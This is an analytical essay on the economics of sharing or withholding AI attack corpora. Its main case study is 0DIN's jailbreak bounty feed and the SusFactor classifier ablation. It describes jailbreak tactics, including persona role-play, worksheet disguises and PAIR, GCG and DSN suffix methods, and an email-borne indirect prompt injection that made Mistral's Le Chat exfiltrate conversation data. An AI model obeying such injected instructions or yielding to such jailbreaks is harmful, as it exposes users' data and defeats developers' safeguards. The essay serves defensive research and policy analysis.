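# Why Companies Withhold AI Attack Data, and What It Does to Collective Defence

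## What AI attack data is and why firms share or withhold it

AI attack data, or an attack corpus, is a stored collection of inputs that people or programs wrote to make an AI system break its rules. A corpus often also contains the system's responses and labels that record which attempts succeeded. The laboratories that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, collect many of these inputs, as do vendors that sell security for the models. Defenders need this data to train models to refuse the attacks in it and to build filters that recognise similar ones. But an outsider who obtains the data can use the attacks that work, and a competitor can use it to build the same filter. Each holder therefore has to decide whether to publish its corpus, sell it, share it with a few peers or keep it private. That choice affects collective defence, which is how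 well all the firms and users who face the same attacks can resist them.

### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and guardrails

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classes jailbreaks as direct prompting attacks, in which the attacker is the system's user. In some jailbreaks, the user asks the model to role-play a persona that conflicts with its rules. In others, the user writes the request in a code or rare language that the model can read but that its safety training hardly covered.

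In a prompt injection, a model obeys instructions from an untrusted source as if its user or operator had given them. A chatbot's operator normally supplies a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that comes before anything the user types. A direct prompt injection is text from the user that overrides those instructions. An indirect prompt injection is hidden in a document, web page or email that the model reads while working for someone else. The attacker never has to use the system, and the user is often the victim. NIST says the weakness arises because language models receive data and instructions through a single channel, and compares it to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which a database runs a visitor's text as a command. The damage can be greater when the model is an agent, a system that can send messages or run code, because it can act on a hidden instruction.

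Some attacks are transferable, meaning they work on models other than the one they were first found on. This is much of the reason one firm's attack data is valuable to another. It also means that a firm that publishes an attack on its own product may expose a competitor's product.

A common defence is the guardrail classifier, a separate and usually smaller model that scores inputs or outputs and blocks those that look like attacks. Developers train it on attacks from the corpus and on harmless messages. NIST regards such classifiers as a supplementary layer because attackers can fool them too, and they may fail on the same inputs as the model they protect.

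### Measuring a guardrail

Suppose a tester sets a classifier to block every input that scores above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Four attacks score 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30. Five harmless messages score 0.70, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. One attack in four gets through, so the attack success rate is 25%. The classifier wrongly blocks one harmless message in five, so the false positive rate is 20%. If the tester raises the limit to 0.75, the false positive rate drops to zero, but two attacks get through and the attack success rate doubles to 50%.

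A third measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), does not depend on where the limit is set. It is the probability that a classifier scores a random attack above a random harmless input, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. The example has 20 possible pairs of an attack and a harmless message. The attack at 0.60 scores below one harmless message and the attack at 0.30 scores below two, so 17 of the 20 pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.85.

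Writers use "attack success rate" for both the share of attacks that get past a classifier and the share that change the model's behaviour. The 25% above is the first kind. If the model behind the classifier then refuses the one attack that got through, the second rate is zero. A reported rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of the two it measures.

A good AUROC also does not guarantee a usable product, because nearly all real traffic is harmless. If a service receives a million messages a day and 1,000 of them are attacks, a classifier with a 1% false positive rate blocks 9,990 harmless messages a day, about ten for every attack. For this reason, *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) reports both AUROC and the share of attacks that a classifier catches at false positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. On one set of harmless prompts, *GuardrailAgent* (2026)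 gives false positive rates of 0.1% for Llama Guard 4, 0.6% for PromptGuard, 1.6% for the paper's own system and 2.2% for OpenAI's moderation tool. In the example above, these rates would mean between about 1,000 and 22,000 wrongly blocked messages a day.

### Who holds attack data, and what a record contains

Laboratories get attack data from red-teaming, in which staff or contractors attack the laboratories' own models, and from users who attack the live product. Security vendors see the traffic that their guardrails screen for customers. Bounty programmes pay outsiders for new attacks, and contest organisers gather many at once from entrants who try to break the same targets. Academics compile attacks from earlier papers, online forums and their own experiments. Attackers keep collections too. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) cites a count of 131 jailbreak communities on platforms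 such as Reddit and Discord.

Hong, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, released JailbreakDB, a public corpus that merges 14 sources into 445,752 distinct jailbreak records and adds 1,094,122 harmless prompts for comparison. Each record holds a system prompt, a user prompt, and labels for whether the text is a jailbreak, where it came from and which tactic it uses. Hong and colleagues complain that public corpora rarely state what the attacker needed to know or what resources the attack required. A firm that collects attacks on its own product can fill such gaps, and can add the model version, the date, the response and whether a later fix stopped the attack. A record in a private corpus may well be worth more than one in a public corpus, though outsiders cannot check.

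### From full publication to secrecy

Full publication, as with JailbreakDB, lets anyone download the text and labels. Any defender can train on the data, even one with no budget, but attackers can read it too.

A holder can also publish late. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder of a flaw tells the maker of the system first and the public later, on an agreed or announced timetable. The period in between, called the embargo, gives the maker time to repair the flaw, but other firms with the same weakness can use that time only if somebody tells them about it. Delay also makes the information less valuable. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Security Priorities* that a vulnerability found today may become irrelevant within months as models change.

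Some holders of attack data release only metadata (counts, tactics, targets and success rates), without the attack text. A competitor then learns that a type of attack is spreading but must reconstruct examples itself to train a classifier.

Paid access usually means subscribing to a threat feed, a regularly updated supply of attack data. 0DIN, a bounty programme, sells early access to jailbreaks. Poorer defenders may be unable to afford paid access, while attackers can buy it unless the seller checks who is buying. Closed groups restrict access by membership instead of price. The Frontier Model Forum, to which the largest laboratories belong, works this way, as do Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs), through which firms in one sector exchange information on threats.

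Under full secrecy, only the owner has the data, but its customers still get some benefit because they use a filter trained on it. A firm can combine several of these options, for instance by selling new attacks, publishing old ones and keeping a few secret permanently as test items.

### Commercial reasons and safety reasons

A vendor can block attacks that its competitors miss if its classifier was trained on attacks they have never seen, and publishing that data would end the advantage. It would also end subscription income, since few customers will pay for data they can download for free. Publishing can hurt a firm's reputation too, because a list of successful attacks on its product shows where the product failed.

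Firms also withhold attack data for legal reasons. A record that a firm knew of a flaw may help a customer who later sues. Exchanging information with competitors can also raise concerns under competition law, and *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) suggests an exemption for AI safety. The proposed exemption is modelled on the US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which gave firms an antitrust exemption for exchanging information on cyber threats.

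A firm that shares in confidence also has to trust the recipient. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) recounts two cases from 2003 involving the Computer Emergency Response Team, a reporting centre sponsored by the US government. In one, Next Generation Software Services broke with the centre, claiming that the centre had passed the company's reports to potential competitors. In the other, a hacker intercepted the centre's documents and posted details of a flaw in Sun Microsystems software to a public mailing list.

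Firms also withhold attack data for safety reasons. Publishing it may give attackers methods they could not have found themselves. It may also spoil held-out test sets, which testers keep hidden from the people who build the systems being tested. Once the test items or close copies of them enter training data, scores rise without any gain in protection. NIST accepts that limiting public information may make attacks harder, but adds that such limits can also hinder legitimate uses.

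Firms may withhold attack data for safety, to protect subscription income, or, often, for both reasons. Outsiders have trouble telling which reasons are at work because the firm withholds the data in every case. They would need to know whether the attacks still work and against whom, and that evidence is in the withheld data. A firm also loses nothing by citing safety, which sounds better than subscription income.

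A firm's stated reasons for withholding attacks can be partly checked. The worry about arming attackers should fade once the makers of the affected systems have fixed the flaw, so a firm with only this worry should be willing to publish old attacks and release metadata on new ones. A firm that will sell the same text to any buyer cannot be very worried about attackers getting it. Neither check is decisive. An old attack may work again after small changes, and the worry about spoiling a test lasts as long as the test is in use.

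The harm that withholding does to other defenders is also hard to observe. Gekker and colleagues write that failures or attacks discovered by one organisation often remain unknown to others until they recur. This is expert judgement, not a count of cases, and several of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming and security assessments to laboratories. They disclose that the paper's recommendations could enlarge Irregular's market.

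### What economic models predict

Economists studied the same choice two decades ago, when the US government was urging firms to tell each other about computer break-ins. Their models are still useful because, as *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) points out, incentives in AI safety can have the same structure as those in information security.

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003) model two risk-neutral firms in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*. Firm *i* spends *x<sub>i</sub>* on security, shares a fraction θ<sub>i</sub> of what it learns from that spending with the other firm, and loses a fixed sum *L<sub>i</sub>* if an intruder succeeds. Its probability of a breach, *P<sub>i</sub>*(*x<sub>i</sub>*, θ<sub>j</sub>*x<sub>j</sub>*), therefore falls with its own spending and with the shared portion of the other firm's spending, in each case at a diminishing rate.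 Each firm chooses *x<sub>i</sub>* to minimise its total expected cost, *P<sub>i</sub>L<sub>i</sub>* + *x<sub>i</sub>*.

In the simple case, a dollar shared by another firm protects a firm as well as a dollar of its own. If two firms would each spend 10 alone, and an authority makes both share half, each spends 10 minus half of what the other spends, or 6.67. Each firm then has the same protection as before at two thirds of the cost.

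In general, sharing information may raise or lower a firm's security. Gordon and colleagues give an example in which a firm that receives shared information cuts its security spending from 1.70 to 1.56, and its probability of a breach rises slightly, from 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm is still better off because its total expected cost falls from about 1.89 to 1.75. A sharing scheme can therefore lower every member's costs while making each of them slightly more likely to be breached.

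All of this assumes that someone enforces the sharing. Gordon and colleagues conclude that when the firms choose how much to share (θ) for themselves, both choose zero. If firm 1 shares more, firm 2 can spend less. Firm 2 then has less to share in return, and firm 1's costs rise. Free riding, or benefiting from what others share while sharing nothing, thus prevents an arrangement that would have helped both firms.

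The result does not depend on rivalry between the firms. Gordon and colleagues assume that each firm's loss stays the same whatever happens to the other, and they note that a firm which profits from its rival's breaches has a further reason to keep quiet. They also cite a 2002 survey in which about 48% of respondents told nobody after a security incident and fewer than 10% told an ISAC. They propose charging each member for the other members' losses, less a fixed subsidy, which requires a central body that can verify every member's losses.

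Gal-Or and Ghose add competition between firms and reach a more hopeful result. In their model, two firms sell competing products. Each decides how much to invest in security and how much information to share, then sets its price. Sharing is a risk for the firm that does it, because news of its breaches may leak and frighten customers. It also helps the rival by making its security cheaper and its customers more confident.

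In the model, a firm still shares up to a point, because a rival with stronger demand raises its price, which allows the sharer to charge more as well. A firm gains more from weaker price competition when the two products are closer substitutes, so sharing increases with competition. It also increases with firm size. Sharing and investment are what economists call strategic complements, meaning that more of either by one firm leads the other to do more of both.

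The result holds only if the information makes customers more willing to buy from the firm that receives it, and if a rival's investment in security does not take too many of the sharer's customers. If the information reduces demand, neither firm shares anything. The incentive to share is also weaker when the cost of security grows with sales, because shared information then lowers the rival's cost per unit and the rival may cut its price. Even in favourable conditions, the firms share less than would maximise their joint profit, and even the amount that would maximise joint profit is less than is best for society when customers' interests are included. Gal-Or and Ghose therefore favour letting firms coordinate on sharing but not on prices.

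More recent work on machine learning reaches the opposite conclusion about competition. *Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2023) models firms deciding whether to pool training data. More data lowers a firm's production costs, with diminishing returns, and each firm agrees to pool only if it expects a higher profit. In the model, firms share more readily when their products differ and when the learning task is hard.

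A firm with a lot of data will not pool with a firm that has little. The minimum share a rival must bring can be calculated from the paper's formula for firms that compete on quantity. In the easiest learning task the formula allows, and with product similarity at 0.8 (where 1 would mean identical products), a firm gains from pooling only if its rival brings at least 39% of the combined data. At a similarity of 0.4, the rival must bring at least about 31%.

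The two models disagree because they make different assumptions about what happens when a rival improves. In the main version of Gal-Or and Ghose's model, the stronger rival charges more, while in Tsoy and Konstantinov's it has lower costs and takes business from its competitors. Which model fits the AI security market depends on whether one vendor's better guardrail makes customers more willing to deploy AI at all or merely moves them from one vendor to another. If it mostly moves them between vendors, the vendor with the most attack data has the least reason to share it.

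A contract may be able to overcome firms' reluctance to share data with competitors. Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau (2026), in *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors*, study firms that compete on the quality of their models. They think such firms are highly unlikely to share everything, even though doing so would maximise total profit, because it would shift market share to the firms that started with less data. Under their contract, a trusted intermediary gives the firm with the most data everything the others have. Each smaller firm receives just enough to keep its model's precision in the same proportion to the leader's as before. Relative market shares stay the same, every firm gains by the same percentage, and no firm can do better by understating how much data it holds.

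This is hard to apply to attack data mainly because it assumes that all records come from the same distribution, so that only their number matters. One attack of a new type may be worth more than thousands of variations on an old one. None of these models includes an attacker who learns how to attack from what the firms share.

### Ten vendors

A small example shows both the private and the collective effects of sharing, and can also include the attacker. Ten vendors each hold a corpus. Each corpus is worth 1 to every vendor that has it, including its owner. Publishing a corpus reduces its owner's payoff by 3 because the owner loses an advantage. The table shows one vendor's payoff.

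| What the other nine do | This vendor withholds | This vendor publishes or contributes |
|---|---|---|
| All publish | 10 | 7 |
| None publish | 1 | −2 |
| All belong to a club that admits only contributors | 1 | 7 |

If the other vendors all publish, a vendor has ten corpora whether or not it publishes its own, and it loses 3 by publishing. If no other vendor publishes, it has one corpus and would still lose 3 by publishing. Withholding is better by 3 in both cases, so ten vendors who each reason correctly end up with 1 each, when they would have had 7 each if all had published.

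If a club admits only contributors, a vendor that stays out loses access to the other nine corpora, so it now receives 7 by joining and 1 by staying out. With *m* members, each receives *m* − 3, so joining is better only if the club has at least five members. With four, each gets no more than it would alone. A member can still share its least valuable records and keep the best.

Now suppose each publication also helps attackers, which harms each of the ten vendors by *a*. Before counting that harm, one more publication gives the other vendors 9 in total and loses its owner 3. The harm to the group is 10*a*, so publishing helps the group only if 9 − 3 − 10*a* is positive, which means *a* must be below 0.6. The vendor withholds whether or not *a* is below 0.6, since it does so even when *a* is zero, so an outsider can't learn anything about *a* from the fact that a vendor withholds.

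The limit of 0.6 is sensitive to the other numbers. If the corpora overlap, so that another vendor's corpus is worth only 0.5, the limit drops to 0.15. If the owner's lost advantage becomes extra sales for its competitors, the group does not lose the 3, and the limit rises to 0.9. A closed club may also have a lower *a* than open publication, because fewer people see the text, and could then be worthwhile where publication is not. The sums leave out users outside the ten vendors, although they suffer from the attacks and benefit from the defences.

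Researchers can measure some of these quantities. They can estimate a corpus's value to another vendor by training a classifier with and without it and comparing attack success rates at the same false positive rate. They can inspect the overlap between two corpora if both holders allow it. There is at least some overlap, since Hong and colleagues had duplicates to remove when they merged their 14 sources. The prices buyers pay for early access give a rough estimate of what sharing would cost the owner, though they also reflect convenience and support. Researchers can also check the records of existing clubs to see whether members contribute anything of value.

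The cost *a* is the hardest to estimate. Experiments can show how much published examples improve an attacker's results, but *a* depends on the improvement over what attackers already have. One count alone found 131 jailbreak communities, so publishing a well-known jailbreak may give attackers close to no extra help. For a new attack on a product that nobody has fixed yet, *a* could easily exceed 0.6.

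## 0DIN: a bounty programme that sells early access to jailbreaks

Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, founded the 0Day Investigative Network (0DIN) in 2024 to buy attacks on AI systems from independent researchers. 0DIN reports each attack to the makers of the affected systems, sells access to the details, and later publishes some of them. The launch announcement, *Keeping GenAI technologies secure is a shared responsibility*, presents 0DIN as a successor to earlier programmes that paid outsiders for software flaws, including iDefense's in 2002 and the Zero Day Initiative in 2005.

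Mozilla Corporation owns 0DIN, according to 0DIN's privacy notice (0DIN, 2025). 0DIN is a business as well as a bounty programme, and on its home page it describes the supply of fresh attacks as "the engine behind everything we sell".

### From submission to publication

Under 0DIN's terms, last updated on 2 October 2026, a researcher first sends an abstract, which describes the flaw in general terms and lists the models it affects (0DIN, 2026). Within three business days, 0DIN says whether the flaw is in scope and gives a likely range for the bounty. The researcher therefore knows what the attack might earn before deciding whether to send it in full.

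0DIN tries to validate the attack within two weeks, and the researcher must keep the details confidential during that time. The flaw must be original and unpublished, and affect the latest generation of a commonly used model. Bounties are at 0DIN's discretion and generally go up to $500 for low severity, $2,500 for medium, $5,000 for high and $15,000 for severe. A jailbreak's starting severity can be anywhere from low to high. A flaw in an application qualifies only if it begins with a prompt injection and ends in an unauthorised action, such as reading private data (low to medium) or running code (high to severe).

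The terms also cover duplicate reports. For a low-severity flaw, the first researcher to report it gets the full bounty, the second gets half and the third a fifth. 0DIN must therefore have a fair idea of how often researchers find the same attack independently. That figure would be useful to outsiders, because a criminal could probably also find an attack that several researchers found independently, so publishing it would do less harm.

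If 0DIN and the researcher agree a contract, 0DIN commits to paying within 30 days. The researcher must then keep the jailbreak confidential until the public disclosure date, so anyone who wants to warn other firms sooner has to turn down the money.

After the agreement, 0DIN tries to reach the maker of the affected system through the maker's published security contact or, failing that, a list of standard email addresses. It gives the maker an overview of the flaw, and the maker can opt in to receive the full report.

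The timetable for publication depends on whether the flaw is in an application or a model. If it is in an application, 0DIN gives the maker up to 120 days to repair it. If three attempts to reach the maker fail over two weeks, 0DIN publishes within 30 days. 0DIN sets no deadline for publishing a flaw in a model. It publishes the details once it decides, in its "sole discretion", that the flaw "no longer materially impacts mainstream models".

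Figueroa (2025), who runs 0DIN, writes in *ODIN Product Launch* that a newly validated jailbreak reaches paying customers' threat feed within hours. The terms let Mozilla use all submissions, and they set no minimum delay between telling the model's maker and telling customers. A customer may therefore be reading a working attack while the maker is still deciding whether to ask for the full report.

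### Two published cases

0DIN's *Multiple Model Guardrail Jailbreak via "Interactive Lab Worksheet" Tactic* describes a jailbreak that disguises a forbidden request as a form for the model to fill in. 0DIN lists 21 affected models from eight developers. It dates the disclosure to 18 December 2025 and the publication to 20 July 2026, 214 days later. It rates the attack's social impact as a "significant risk" but its severity as low, so the finder probably earned no more than $500.

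In July, 0DIN published a summary, the list of models and some test information. It still gives only customers the full prompts, their variants and the rules for detecting them. If 0DIN applied its present standard in July, it had already judged that the attack no longer mattered much to mainstream models. That judgement would have weakened the safety reason for withholding the full prompts, but the commercial reason would have remained.

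The second case is an indirect prompt injection. 0DIN's *Mistral LeChat Data Exfiltration via Email Embedded Indirect Prompt Injection* describes how instructions hidden in an email make Le Chat, the French company Mistral's chatbot, send data from the victim's conversation to the attacker. 0DIN published the report on 5 March 2026, 190 days after disclosure on 27 August 2025. Application flaws now get 120 days, but the longer wait did not necessarily breach the policy, because the 120 days depend on 0DIN reaching the maker and the terms may have been different in 2025. 0DIN also files the flaw under guardrail jailbreaks, so it may have classed it as a model flaw.

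### Who decides when a model is safe

There is a reasonable argument for having no deadline on model flaws. The maker of an application can usually repair it alone, but a jailbreak may work on models from many developers, as the worksheet attack did on models from eight. A fixed date would expose whichever developer was slowest to fix the flaw.

But early access is worth more to a customer the longer a flaw stays unpublished, and 0DIN alone decides how long that is. The terms do not define "mainstream models" or give a test for when a flaw has stopped affecting them, and researchers agree to keep quiet until 0DIN publishes. 0DIN could therefore delay publication for money without breaking its terms, though this does not show that it does. A long default deadline, with published reasons for each extension, would protect developers who are slow to fix flaws nearly as well and leave less to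 0DIN's judgement.

In *Everything Old Is New Again*, Albert recalls that thirty years ago, advocates of full disclosure argued that companies would not fix their software unless someone called them out in public, while companies feared attacks on products they had not yet fixed. The compromise was coordinated disclosure, which kept flaws under embargo until a set date. 0DIN's terms for model flaws keep the embargo but set no end date.

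### The count of hidden reports

0DIN's *Public Disclosures* page lists the published reports and shows how many others are hidden. In August 2026 there were 92 public reports and 767 hidden ones, and the page offered customers "hundreds of days of early access".

| Count | Public | Hidden | Public share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0DIN, 15 March | 61 | 601 | 9.2% |
| 0DIN, 6 May | 80 | 698 | 10.3% |
| 0DIN, August | 92 | 767 | 10.7% |
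| 0DIN, 22 October | 92 | 795 | 10.4% |
| 0DIN, 24 November | 92 | 796 | 10.4% |

Between March and November, the total number of reports grew by 226, while the number of public reports grew by 31. The public count has not changed since August.

These totals could have an innocent explanation. If most of the 796 hidden attacks still work on current models, then 0DIN is following its policy and the problem lies with the developers. If most of them stopped working months ago, 0DIN is more likely withholding them for commercial reasons. It could settle this by publishing the age of the hidden reports and the share that still succeed. It should be able to measure that share, since it sells a scanner that runs its attacks against current models on a schedule.

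### What customers buy and what everyone gets

According to 0DIN, the feed's free plan includes a dashboard, the metadata of each report, and packs of probes, which are automated tests that send attacks to a model and record the responses. The attack prompts, the models' responses, API access and bulk export require a paid Team or Enterprise plan. But a probe has to contain or generate the attack it sends, so the free packs presumably include some attack text.

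Paying customers also get leaked system prompts from other companies' products, grouped by vendor. These are harder to describe as defence. A customer could learn from them how prompts leak, but they would be more directly useful to someone planning to attack or copy the product a prompt came from.

Section 1 suggested that a firm which sells attack text to any buyer cannot be very worried about attackers getting it. 0DIN doesn't quite fit that description, because its customers sign a service agreement and need multi-factor login to access the feed. But 0DIN's description of the feed mentions no check on what buyers intend to do with it, and Product Hunt's listing, *0DIN.ai Threat Intel*, recommends it to "offensive operators" as well as defensive ones. That phrase normally refers to penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their own systems, but a seller that advertises to them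 still needs some way to tell them from criminals.

However, 0DIN also gives away a fair amount of data. Since May 2026 it has released its public disclosures every week as a dataset that anyone may reuse, even commercially, if they give credit. Most records contain only metadata (Thal, 2026, *Public Disclosures Corpus on Hugging Face and Mozilla Data Collective*). A small subset that 0DIN has vetted also contains prompts, responses, variants for different industries and detection rules. Thal, who writes for 0DIN, says this subset will grow as more disclosures clear review.

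0DIN also offers a free scanner that companies can run on their own machines. 0DIN counts 179 probes in it, covering 35 families of vulnerability. These came from the wider community, and daily.dev, a news site for developers, reports that 0DIN added six exclusive probes from its bounty programme. The hosted scanner has more than 400 probes. The free scanner therefore includes few of the attacks that 0DIN paid for.

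The third gift is an integration with PyRIT, Microsoft's free toolkit for testing AI systems. *The 0DIN Threat Feed, Live Inside Microsoft PyRIT* (Thal, 2026) describes two separate parts. PyRIT includes six fixed datasets of 0DIN attacks that anyone can use. It also has a loader for the live feed, but the loader works only with a key from a paid subscription. In June 2026 the feed held more than 800 reports and 1,300 sample prompts. Only the six datasets add to what defenders can use if they can't afford a subscription. The loader makes the paid product more convenient for existing customers and advertises it to everyone else.

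### An experiment on the value of the feed

0DIN's strongest evidence that its private data matters comes from SusFactor, a guardrail classifier it trained partly on the feed. *SusFactor*, by Silverstein, Golub and colleagues, reports an ablation, an experiment that removes one ingredient to see how much worse the result is. All five authors work for 0DIN.

Silverstein and colleagues trained the main version on 68,935 examples. Of these, 3,426 were attacks from the feed, 15,000 were attacks from WildJailbreak, a public dataset, and 513 were attacks from a small public collection. The other 49,996 examples were harmless, though about half of them looked like attacks. The researchers then trained a second version on the same data without the feed's attacks.

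They tested both versions on two public benchmarks. They took 338 attacks that had succeeded against a model and 100 harmless prompts from JailbreakBench, and 1,699 human-labelled prompts from WildGuardTest. SusFactor flags any prompt that scores above 0.5, and the attack success rates below are the share of attacks it did not flag.

| Measure | With the feed | Without the feed |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench, attack success rate | 12.1% | 77.5% |
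| JailbreakBench, false positive rate | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| JailbreakBench, AUROC | 0.954 | 0.733 |
| WildGuardTest, AUROC | 0.878 | 0.800 |
| Attack success rate by type: PAIR | 11.6% | 31.9% |
| GCG | 12.5% | 86.3% |
| DSN, aimed at Llama 2 | 11.7% | 85.1% |
| DSN, aimed at Vicuna | 12.6% | 95.8% |

PAIR, GCG and DSN are published methods for generating jailbreaks. PAIR uses one language model to keep rewriting a forbidden request as a plausible story or piece of research until another model complies. GCG and DSN leave the request in plain words and add a near-gibberish suffix, automatically tuned against a particular model.

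Without the feed, 262 of the 338 attacks got through, compared with 41 with it. Silverstein and colleagues conclude that a modest number of real attacks from skilled people has a disproportionately large effect, and that synthetic data cannot replace them. They attribute the smaller loss on WildGuardTest to its similarity to WildJailbreak, which both versions were trained on.

### How much of the effect comes from the feed

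The result is less remarkable than the feed's 5% share of the training examples makes it look. Most of the examples are harmless prompts, and a classifier learns about attacks mainly from attacks. The feed supplies 18% of those (3,426 of 18,939). The training procedure also draws feed examples about twice as often as their number would suggest, to stop larger sources from swamping them. The feed therefore makes up roughly 30% of the attacks the classifier is trained on in each pass through the data, a large enough share that it ought to matter.

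The choice of threshold exaggerates the difference. Both versions flag at 0.5, but the version without the feed hardly flags anything there, harmless or not. Its false positive rate is 1%, against 9% for the full version. Silverstein and colleagues point this out and call the low rate degenerate. A fairer comparison would lower the threshold of the version without the feed until that version also flagged 9 of the 100 harmless prompts, which would let it catch more attacks.

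They do not report that comparison, but the AUROC limits what it could show. If the weaker version caught a share *t* of the attacks while flagging nine of the 100 harmless prompts, each of those attacks would score above at least the other 91, so the AUROC would be at least 0.91*t*. The actual AUROC is 0.733, so *t* can be at most about 0.81, and at least 19% of attacks would still get through. At equal false positive rates, then, removing the feed raises the attack success rate from 12.1% to somewhere between 19% and 77.5%. The feed does help on this benchmark, and 0DIN could easily calculate how much.

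A customer would be unlikely to use either threshold for automatic blocking. In the example service from section 1, a false positive rate of 9% would mean blocking about 90,000 harmless messages a day. 0DIN recommends a strict threshold for automatic blocking, with human review for less certain cases. It is not known what the feed adds at a strict threshold.

Silverstein and colleagues trained each version only once, from the same random starting point, and give no confidence intervals for the comparison. Retraining the same classifier can produce somewhat different results. Chance seems unlikely to explain the 0.22 fall in AUROC, but it could account for a good part of the smaller fall on WildGuardTest.

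Another complication probably makes the experiment understate what 0DIN's feed contributes. SusFactor builds on an encoder, a network that turns text into numbers, which 0DIN had already trained to recognise similar jailbreaks so that its reviewers could catch duplicate submissions. If the second version started from the same encoder, as "otherwise-identical" implies, it may have learned something from 0DIN's submissions before the experiment began.

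The attacks that got through cast the most serious doubt on Silverstein and colleagues' view that the result is a sign of the "novel, real-world attack signal" a bounty programme produces. By far the largest losses are on GCG and DSN, which are published, automated methods, and GCG dates from 2023. The loss is much smaller on PAIR, whose attacks read like something a person might write. The most likely explanation is that the feed contains suffix attacks similar to GCG and the public data in the mix had too few of them.

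If so, open data might have filled the gap. Anyone can generate suffix attacks with the published methods, and there is evidence that a classifier can learn to catch them without 0DIN's help. 0DIN reports that Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier from Meta, let through 2.1% of the DSN attacks, while SusFactor let through about 12%. Prompt Guard 2's weakness was the PAIR attacks, of which it missed about 80%. The two classifiers' overall AUROCs on JailbreakBench are close (0.954 and 0.946), and 0DIN does not claim a significant lead.

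The ablation removed 3,426 attacks without replacing them. Replacing them with the same number of public attacks, including suffix attacks, would show how much of the benefit is specific to the feed. A third version with randomly chosen public attacks would separate the effect of variety from the effect of quantity.

The feed could contain attacks from JailbreakBench, since the benchmark is public and a bounty hunter could submit one. Silverstein and colleagues looked for copies and found no exact match, even after allowing for differences in formatting, but their check might miss a reworded copy.

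### The value of the data and the value of keeping it secret

The experiment measures what a defender gains from having the 3,426 attacks, and its result is evidence that the data is valuable. It provides no evidence that secrecy is valuable, because the result would have been the same if 0DIN had posted all the attacks online the day before.

If anything, a large effect strengthens the case for publication. Silverstein and colleagues write that open-source classifiers tend to share blind spots because they train on the same small pool of public datasets. If 3,426 attacks can close such a blind spot, every developer without them is leaving users exposed. In the ten-vendor example of section 1, such a corpus would be worth a lot to each of the other nine vendors.

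Two arguments remain for keeping the feed private. The first is that attackers would read a public feed. The experiment does not test this, because it includes no attacker who learns. The second is that subscriptions help pay for bounties. If 0DIN gave everything away, it might have no money to buy more attacks, and the public would get one large corpus with no later additions.

The second argument depends on how much the bounties cost. At the current rates, if all 888 reports counted in November were low severity and each had a single finder, the bounties would total at most $444,000. The true total could be much higher, since some hidden reports may have earned thousands of dollars, and 0DIN also has to pay the staff who validate the reports. Still, the sum is small enough that a foundation, a government or a group of laboratories could plausibly pay for the attacks and make them public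 once developers had fixed their models.

0DIN might also be able to publish more without losing the early access it advertises. That advantage ends when a report is published, so releasing the full prompts with the report would not reduce it. But doing so would give competitors training data, and the SusFactor experiment suggests that old attacks remain useful for training. The suffix attacks in JailbreakBench target Llama 2 and Vicuna, which are several generations out of date, and the feed still helped to catch them.

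The experiment also doesn't test freshness, for the same reason, though freshness is the main reason to subscribe to a feed instead of buying a dataset once. Silverstein and colleagues call SusFactor a "living defense" that will improve with monthly or quarterly retraining. To test this, they could train one version on reports up to January and another on those up to June, then try both on attacks from July. The benefit of retraining also depends on how many new attacks arrive. They describe submissions as coming in daily, but the total on the disclosures page rose by only one between 22 October and 24 November. This is weak evidence of a slowdown, because many submissions may fail validation or wait in a queue, but a subscriber would want to know whether there was one.

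### Paid threat intelligence in ordinary cybersecurity

Companies sold information about software attacks long before they sold jailbreaks. The closest parallel to 0DIN is the Zero Day Initiative, now part of the security company Trend, which buys reports of flaws from researchers and passes them to the software's makers. Its *Disclosure Policy* gives a maker that responds 120 days to fix the flaw, the same period that 0DIN allows for applications. The Zero Day Initiative can extend this deadline, but if the maker misses it without a good explanation, it publishes a limited advisory that includes ways users can protect themselves.

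Customers of the Zero Day Initiative also benefit before the public does, because Trend may immediately give them filters that block attacks on the flaw. A filter protects customers without showing them the attack. 0DIN also sells detection rules, and SusFactor works in a similar way, but 0DIN's paid plans include the attack text as well. Some customers need that text, for instance to train their own classifier. For those who only want protection, a filter would be enough and would carry less risk of a leak.

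Research on paid threat intelligence gives some idea of how private feeds affect collective defence. *A Different Cup of TI?* (Bouwman et al., 2020) compared the feeds of two leading vendors and found very little overlap. A company that bought only one would have missed most of what was in the other. If even leading vendors each see a small and different part of the threat, no single subscription comes close to covering it, and the gains from pooling could be large.

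The same may not hold for jailbreaks. Ordinary threat feeds consist largely of indicators, such as the addresses of attackers' servers and the fingerprints of malicious files. A defender who has an indicator can block that server or file, but learns little about the next one. Jailbreaks have more in common with each other. A classifier trained on one vendor's role-play attacks may well block another vendor's, even if the two corpora share no records. Low overlap between two jailbreak feeds would therefore overstate how much each customer is missing.

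A better test would be to train one classifier on each feed and see how many of the other feed's attacks it catches. If the classifiers catch nearly all of them, withholding does other defenders little harm. If they catch only a few, customers need several subscriptions to get the protection one shared corpus could provide, and firms that can't afford any have even less protection.

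## Lakera: a private attack corpus and a private test

Lakera, a security company based in Zurich and San Francisco, sells a guardrail called Lakera Guard. Unlike 0DIN, it does not sell attacks, and it keeps most of its attack data private. Much of its attack data came from members of the public, who supplied it for free while playing a game. Lakera also owns a private test that compares Lakera Guard with other vendors' products.

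### How a game became training data

The game, Gandalf, grew out of a hackathon at Lakera in which one team of staff defended a language model that held a password and another tried to extract it. Lakera put the game online in May 2023. Players message the model until it reveals the password, then enter it in a separate box to reach the next level. Lakera's *Who is Gandalf* reports close to nine million interactions from more than 200,000 people in about the first 20 days.

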